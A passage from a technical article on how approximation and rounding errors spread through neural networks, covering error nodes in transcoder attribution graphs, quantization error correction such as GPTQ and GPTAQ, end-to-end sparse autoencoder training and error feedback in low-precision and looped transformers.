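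Paths stop at the error nodes that represent the corrections. If each feature receives a fraction $f$ of its incoming influence from them, the share that a researcher can trace back through $n$ steps is

$$(1-f)^n .$$

With $f = 0.2$, 64% remains after two steps, 33% after five and 11% after ten.

Ameisen and colleagues compute a completeness score and a replacement score. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on important nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces all the way back to the input tokens. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", completeness was 0.80 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

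Path length can account for most of the difference. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. With these lengths, the formula gives 0.60 and 0.40. The close match to the scores may be partly luck, because the scores and lengths come from different prompts. Still, the calculation shows how a modest loss at each step can leave most of a long path unexplained.

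Cross-layer transcoders shorten paths by merging steps, which can hide steps the original model needs. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, the per-layer graph had a path through seven successive Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer graph had only features at layer 1. If the original model needs all seven steps to maintain the signal, the simpler graph leaves out six places where an error or an intervention could interrupt it.

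In some cases, error nodes hide nearly all of the model's computation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They could see the features behind the model's refusal but couldn't trace what had activated them.

Attention causes a different kind of gap, because the edges include the effects of changed values but not those of changed attention weights. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. This step can be missing even when the error at every node is low.

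The edge weights also come without a margin of error. They are exact for the local replacement model, but they may differ from the corresponding effects in the original model by an unknown amount. Suppose each edge weight on a five-step path is 20% too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the product of the five weights will typically be off by nearly half. If the errors are all in the same direction, the product could be 2.5 times the correct value or only a third of it.

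*DifFRACT* measures the unexplained share in FLUX.1, an image generator. It uses 32 transcoders to imitate the image and text MLPs in the model's first 16 blocks. Other features supplied 84% of the input in the simplified graphs for text features, but only 46% in those for image features, where error nodes supplied 30%. The error nodes also include features that the researchers did not trace further, to limit computation.

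*DifFRACT* tests its graphs by changing features in the real image generator, using a transcoder only for the MLP whose feature it changes, so errors from the other 31 transcoders can't build up during the test. One experiment tried to correct colours that the generator gets wrong, such as a white stop sign that comes out red, by suppressing a "red" feature along with three others. When those three came from the graph, 82.1% of images had the requested colour. When they were instead chosen because they tended to be active at the same time as the red feature, 76.7% did. This difference was not statistically significant, so the 82.1% is much weaker evidence for the graph than it would seem on its own. The features from the graph did destroy the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%.

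### Checking a multi-layer attribution

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about features by the evidence they need. The strongest claims, those that explain a network's computation, need an intervention and a measurement of how the behaviour changes. For an attribution that spans many layers, a reader can check the following:

1. How did the transcoders score with all layers replaced and errors passed on? If they trained under the same condition, they also need a good score on clean inputs, because they may have learned to compensate for each other.
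2. How much of the influence on the output comes from error nodes? The figure should describe the simplified graph that the reader sees. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and the default version with 55 nodes had 0.70.
3. How many layers of the original model does the path cross? One edge from a cross-layer transcoder can span most of the network.
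4. Could the behaviour depend on where the model attends? If so, the researchers should repeat the intervention with attention free to change.
5. Did they change the first feature in the original model and measure the last one, with the intermediate layers running normally? Confirming each edge separately is much weaker evidence.
6. Does the effect have roughly the predicted size at several strengths, including small ones?
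7. Do features chosen by a simpler method, such as how active they are, produce the same effect?

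## Keeping early errors from growing

The final error depends on the source errors and on what later blocks do to them. An engineer can shrink the most harmful source errors, change how later layers respond to what they inherit, or train an approximation on its effect at the output. (Enforcing small Lipschitz constants during training would also limit growth, but in language models it has cost too much accuracy.)

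### Spending precision where errors travel furthest

Suppose a model has two layers with source errors of 0.02 and 0.04, as fractions of the stream's length. The first layer's error triples on its way to the output, and the second layer's error arrives unchanged. One extra bit per weight roughly halves a layer's rounding error, and there is only enough storage to give it to one layer. If the errors arrive in unrelated directions, the choices are:

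| Layer with the extra bit | First layer's contribution | Second layer's contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.072 |
| Second, which has the larger source error | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.063 |
| First, which contributes more at the end | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.050 |

Ranking the layers by local error picks the wrong layer. If the first error had grown only 1.5-fold, it would have contributed 0.03, and the local ranking would have been right. The same reasoning applies to sparse approximations, where the budget is the number of dictionary features instead of bits.

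Local scores take less compute, though. *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2026) computes a local error score for each block once, then reuses the scores for any storage limit. Using only local scores loses little if errors from all layers persist about equally through the rest of the model. *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* (2024) quantized one layer at a time in OPT-2.7B, an older open model, and found something close to this. Relatively large errors from early layers stayed at about the same relative size through all the later layers. In that case, a local ranking would nearly match a ranking by final relative error, although the output could still be more sensitive to some errors than to others.

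Downstream effects also matter within a layer. GPTQ chooses rounded weights that keep the layer's output close to the original, and it treats every token alike. Xu instead weights each token by how strongly the loss depends on the layer's output there. If $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, the expected loss increase from a weight error $\Delta W$ is proportional to

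$$\mathrm{Tr}(\Delta W\, H\, \Delta W^\top), \qquad H = \frac1n\sum_t \|g_t\|^2\, x_t x_t^\top .$$

GPTQ uses the same formula with every $\|g_t\|^2$ set to 1. In Xu's simulations, the weighted version cut the added loss to about a third at both three and four bits. The simulated tokens differed strongly in importance by design, so the gain in a trained language model could be much smaller.

### Fitting each layer to the inputs it will receive

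Layer-by-layer methods such as GPTQ usually compare the rounded weights with the original weights on the same altered inputs. A perfect fit would therefore reproduce the original layer's response to the inherited error, including any growth. The alternative is to feed the layer its altered inputs but aim at the output of the original model. With $X$ for a layer's original inputs on some calibration text and $\hat X$ for its inputs in the partly quantized model, the objective changes from

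$$\min_{\hat W}\|\hat W\hat X - W\hat X\|^2 \qquad \text{to} \qquad \min_{\hat W}\|\hat W\hat X - WX\|^2 .$$

Arai and Ichikawa (2025), in *Quantization Error Propagation*, shift the weights towards the solution of the second problem before rounding them:

$$W^* = W + \alpha\, W(X-\hat X)\hat X^\top(\hat X\hat X^\top)^{-1} .$$

The strength $\alpha$ runs from 0, which leaves the weights unchanged, to 1, which gives the exact least-squares solution. If a weight of 2 should receive an input of 1 but receives 1.1, full correction changes the weight to 1.82 and restores the output of 2. But if the input is 1.1 on one token and 0.9 on another when both should be 1, the best weight is 1.98, and nearly all the error remains. The correction can remove only the part of the error that is a linear function of the altered inputs.

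*GPTAQ* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) builds this objective into GPTQ, which rounds a weight matrix one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to offset each rounding error. GPTAQ adds a second adjustment at each column to offset the difference between the original and altered values of that column's input. It computes the matrix for this adjustment in advance, so it needs only about 20 more lines of code than GPTQ.

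They tested the two adjustments separately on Llama 3 8B with four-bit weights and activations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Adjustment | Perplexity | Average accuracy on six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.91 | 65.5% |
| New rounding error only (GPTQ) | 7.80 | 67.1% |
| Inherited error only | 7.97 | 69.0% |
| Both (GPTAQ) | 7.36 | 69.6% |

Part of the accuracy gain comes from the order of the steps. GPTAQ rounded the activations before fitting the weights, while GPTQ rounded them afterwards. When Li and colleagues ran GPTQ in GPTAQ's order, its accuracy rose to 68.6%, so correcting for inherited error accounts for only about 1 point of the 2.5-point difference. GPTQ's perplexity hardly changed, at 7.78, so GPTAQ's improvement in perplexity seems to come from the correction.

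The benefit was much larger when there was more error to correct. Perplexity on the same model fell from 102 to 17.9 with two-bit weights and four-bit activations. On Llama 2 13B with three-bit weights and unrounded activations, it fell only from 5.42 to 5.41.

Neither method removes the inherited error from the residual stream. Even if a block's update matched the original update exactly, the skip path would still carry the old error forward, so $e_\ell = e_{\ell-1}$. Removing it would require fitting the block's update to $u_\ell - e_{\ell-1}$, the original update minus the inherited error. Matching the original update also suppresses the whole response, including any counteraction. In the made-up block from the earlier comparison of the two quantization calculations, the response added 9 to the squared error and counteraction subtracted 8.4, so suppressing both would reduce the squared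 error by only 0.6. The correction should help more in models whose gains are well above 1.

### How a correction can backfire

Arai and Ichikawa published a guarantee that their correction never increases the output error. Guo (2026) disproves it in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, using two layers that each multiply by 1. Rounding adds 0.1 to the first weight and subtracts 0.1 from the second. Without correction, an input of 1 becomes $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$, so the errors almost cancel. Correction changes the second weight to $1/1.1 \approx 0.909$, the same rounding error lowers it to 0.809, and the output is 0.89. Correction therefore increases the error from 0.01 to 0.11. If both rounding errors had been $+0.1$, correction would have reduced the error from 0.21 to 0.11.

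Guo also proves that, in a linear network, correction doesn't increase the mean squared output error on the calibration text, on average, under two conditions. The conditions are that each rounding error averages zero whatever the earlier errors were, and that correcting doesn't change how large the rounding errors tend to be. The guarantee fails for networks with ReLU.

Cancellation of this kind seems rare in trained models. Guo measured the overlap between the inherited error and the new one in SmolLM2-135M and Pythia-160M, divided by the energy of the part of the inherited error that the correction can reach. Correction at half strength would hurt if this ratio were above 0.75, but the measured values stayed between $-0.07$ and 0.07. This is consistent with the near-zero cosines that Chen and colleagues found between source and inherited errors in Qwen3-32B.

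Overfitting is the more serious problem. Even when part of the inherited error is unrelated to the layer's inputs, a least-squares fit with $d$ inputs and $n$ calibration tokens will remove about $d/n$ of that part's squared size on the calibration text, and this improvement won't carry over to new text. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, that fraction is half with 8,192 tokens, but only 1.6% with the 262,144 tokens that Li and colleagues used. In Guo's test on Pythia-160M with 4,096 calibration tokens, half-strength correction improved every layer on the calibration text but made about a quarter of the layers worse on other text.

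A partial correction limits the damage. Guo cites figures that Arai and Ichikawa gave their reviewers for Llama 2 7B with three-bit GPTQ weights. Perplexity was 10.88 without correction, 7.90 at half strength and 8.17 at full strength. They attributed the rise between half and full strength to overfitting. In Guo's own tests on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B with four-bit weights, half strength beat plain rounding in all twelve combinations of model, text and calibration sample. The gains were modest. On Wikipedia text, for example, perplexity for Llama 3 8B fell from 8.26 to 8.03.

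On Llama 3 8B, Guo found that choosing each layer's strength by its effect on the final loss did worse in all six comparisons than choosing it by local output error alone. With 4,096 tokens for choosing the strengths, the final-loss rule gave a loss 0.021 lower on those tokens but 0.075 higher on a novel. With 32,768 tokens, the gap on the novel shrank to 0.030. The final-loss rule did better on Qwen3-8B, so it isn't always the wrong choice. But the final loss is a noisy guide when the sample is small, and this is equally true when deciding where to allocate bits.

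A corrected layer can also hide errors from earlier layers. The weight of 1.82 in the earlier example gives the right output for an input of 1.1 but the wrong one for the correct input of 1. Restoring the preceding layer to full precision could therefore make the model worse. Transcoders trained on inputs that included errors from earlier layers behaved the same way when they received clean inputs.

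### Training on the output

Researchers can also train a sparse approximation on the damage it does to the output. For an SAE with feature activations $z$, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* compares the usual local loss with an end-to-end loss:

$$L_{\text{local}} = \|\hat x - x\|^2 + \phi\|z\|_1, \qquad L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat p, p) + \phi\|z\|_1 .$$

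The second term in each keeps the features sparse. To compute the end-to-end loss, the model runs its remaining layers on $\hat x$. Training adjusts only the SAE.

For small errors, KL divergence is approximately $\tfrac12 e^\top M e$, so end-to-end training weights each direction by the output's sensitivity to it. Suppose an SAE can remove only one of two errors, the first with length 3 and sensitivity 0.01, the second with length 1 and sensitivity 1. Local training removes the first because its squared length is 9, compared with 1 for the second, while end-to-end training removes the second because it adds about eleven times as much KL divergence.

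The drawback of ignoring some errors is that the model can reach the right output by a different route, as the four-layer transcoder experiment showed. Penalizing changes in later activations, with a term such as $\beta\sum_{k>\ell}\|\hat h_k-h_k\|^2$, keeps the altered run closer to the original but doesn't guarantee that the layers would respond correctly to an intervention.

End-to-end training also takes more computation than local training. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) estimates that, for six SAEs at a middle layer, running the model can take up to 48 times as much computation. Computing and differentiating the KL divergence takes four times as much computation as a single forward pass. Local training can stop the model at the middle layer, which halves the computation, and can use the same activations for all six SAEs.

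The paper proposes training the SAE locally and then finetuning it on KL divergence and reconstruction error together. The finetuning is compute-intensive, but it makes up only a small part of the training. The effect on interpretability was mixed and depended on the type of SAE and the task, so a better output score did not mean the features were better.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes the opposite approach and adapts the model to the SAE. Later layers can then learn to adjust to the reconstruction errors, much as corrected layers do in a quantized model. But the resulting explanations describe the adapted model, so a researcher would have to check that they also hold for the original.

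### Carrying the rounding error forward

Low-precision arithmetic can lose an update when the model adds it to the residual stream. In bfloat16, the representable numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart, so adding 0.2 to an entry of 100 leaves it at 100. Ten such updates in a row should bring the entry to 102, but it would stay at 100.

Soltanalian (2026), in *When Can Depth Replace Precision?*, analyses a remedy called increment error feedback. The model stores whatever rounding removes from one update and adds it to the next. With $u_k$ for the update, $c_k$ for the stored remainder and $Q$ for rounding,

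$$q_k = Q(u_k+c_{k-1}), \qquad h_k = h_{k-1}+q_k, \qquad c_k = u_k+c_{k-1}-q_k .$$

In the example, the first update rounds to 0 and leaves a remainder of 0.2. The second becomes 0.4, which rounds to 0.5 and leaves $-0.1$. After ten updates the entry is exactly 102. Adding up the steps shows why:

$$h_D = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{D} u_k + c_0 - c_D .$$

All the rounding errors cancel except the last remainder, which is at most half the spacing between numbers. Later updates still depend on a slightly wrong stream, so an error bound needs further terms. For $D$ layers that together approximate a fixed computation, Soltanalian gives

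$$\text{rounding the stream: } E_\infty + \frac{C}{D} + D\rho_z, \qquad \text{feedback: } E_\infty + \frac{C}{D} + \rho\, e^{L_zT} + \eta_G\,\Phi_{L_z}(T) .$$

Here $E_\infty$ is the error that adding layers can't remove, and $C/D$ is the error from using finitely many layers. $\rho_z$ bounds the rounding error of the stream, and $\rho$ bounds that of the stored remainder. $L_z$ is a Lipschitz constant and $T$ is the fixed length of the whole computation, so the exponential bounds how much the remainder's effect can grow. With ordinary rounding, the bound starts to rise beyond about $\sqrt{C/\rho_z}$ layers, whereas with feedback, adding layers doesn't increase the rounding term.

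The bound assumes that updates get smaller as layers are added, which may not hold for separately trained transformers. Feedback also doesn't reduce $\eta_G$, the error in computing the updates, which includes the error caused by rounded weights. The remainder takes extra memory and must be stored at finer precision than the stream, so an engineer with enough memory could simply store the stream in 32 bits instead.

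### Using the same layers repeatedly

A looped transformer runs one stack of layers several times, so 12 layers used four times act like a 48-layer model. Every pass uses the same rounded weights, so if the residual stream changes little between passes, the errors that rounding adds on each pass could point in similar directions. Over six passes, they would then total up to six times the error from one pass, compared with about 2.4 times if their directions were unrelated.

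*LoopQuant* separates the error each pass adds to a clean state from the extra error caused by earlier drift in the state. It first rescales and rotates the activations so that rounding them causes little error in every pass. It then gives some passes more precision than others, and finally tunes a few clipping limits, gains and biases for each pass.

On Nanbeige4.2-3B, with four-bit weights and activations averaging six bits, the first step lowered perplexity from 47.4 to about 28. The second lowered it to 27.1 and the third to 25.8, compared with 24.2 for the unquantized model. Most of the improvement therefore came from reducing the source errors, though the later steps might have contributed more if applied first.

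To allocate precision, *LoopQuant* measures the final loss with different sets of passes at low precision. From these runs it estimates the harm $\phi_t$ from lowering pass $t$, averaged over what the other passes are doing, and the extra harm $\Gamma_{ij}$ from lowering two passes together. It then minimizes

$$\sum_t q_t\phi_t + \lambda\sum_{i<j}q_iq_j\Gamma_{ij},$$

where $q_t$ is 1 for a low-precision pass and 0 otherwise. The table compares this with simpler rules on Huginn, a model with six passes, at the same average of six bits. The unquantized model has a perplexity of 12.10.

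| Rule | Activation bits in passes 1 to 6 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 13.82 |
| Local sensitivity | 4, 8, 4, 8, 8, 4 | 13.05 |
| Marginal sensitivity | 4, 8, 8, 4, 4, 8 | 13.67 |
| Whole run, with interactions | 4, 4, 4, 8, 8, 8 | 12.47 |

The best rule gave the extra bits to the last three passes. If early errors had multiplied strongly, the best rule would probably have favored the early passes instead. Later passes may have reduced some of the early error, or the late activations may have been harder to round.

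The final tuning step penalizes both logit errors on clean states and changes in those errors when the state drifts. A layer that is accurate only on the altered inputs would score badly on the first penalty, so this kind of objective discourages the hidden compensation described above.

### Choosing a remedy

We can use the recurrence $R_\ell^2 \approx G_\ell R_{\ell-1}^2 + Q_\ell$ to compare remedies before building them. The table gives the final relative error for the earlier example, in which each of 64 blocks adds a squared relative source error of 0.0006. The last column shows the effect of lowering every gain by 0.048.

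| Gain on the squared error | No remedy | Source errors halved in length | Gain lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.048 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.967 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Lowering the gain helps more in the first model, and halving the source errors helps more in the second. In practice, an engineer could proceed as follows:

1. Measure each block's source error on clean inputs and its gain on the errors that actually reach it. Check that the recurrence reproduces the final error. If it falls well short, source errors may be reinforcing each other, and the recurrence is a poor basis for choosing.
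2. Change the source errors and gains in the recurrence, one block at a time, to find which matter most. Confirm the main candidates by restoring those blocks to full precision and measuring the KL divergence.
3. If a few blocks' source errors dominate, give those blocks more bits or features. If gains above 1 dominate, correct for inherited error, starting at half strength and with many more calibration tokens than the layer has inputs. If storing the stream in 32 bits removes much of the error, use error feedback or keep the higher precision. For an SAE or transcoder whose reconstruction error says little about its effect on the output, try a short output-based finetune.
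4. Test the result on text from a different source than the calibration text. Then feed clean activations into a middle layer, which should not make the output worse. For a replacement model, also change some features and compare the effects with those in the original model.
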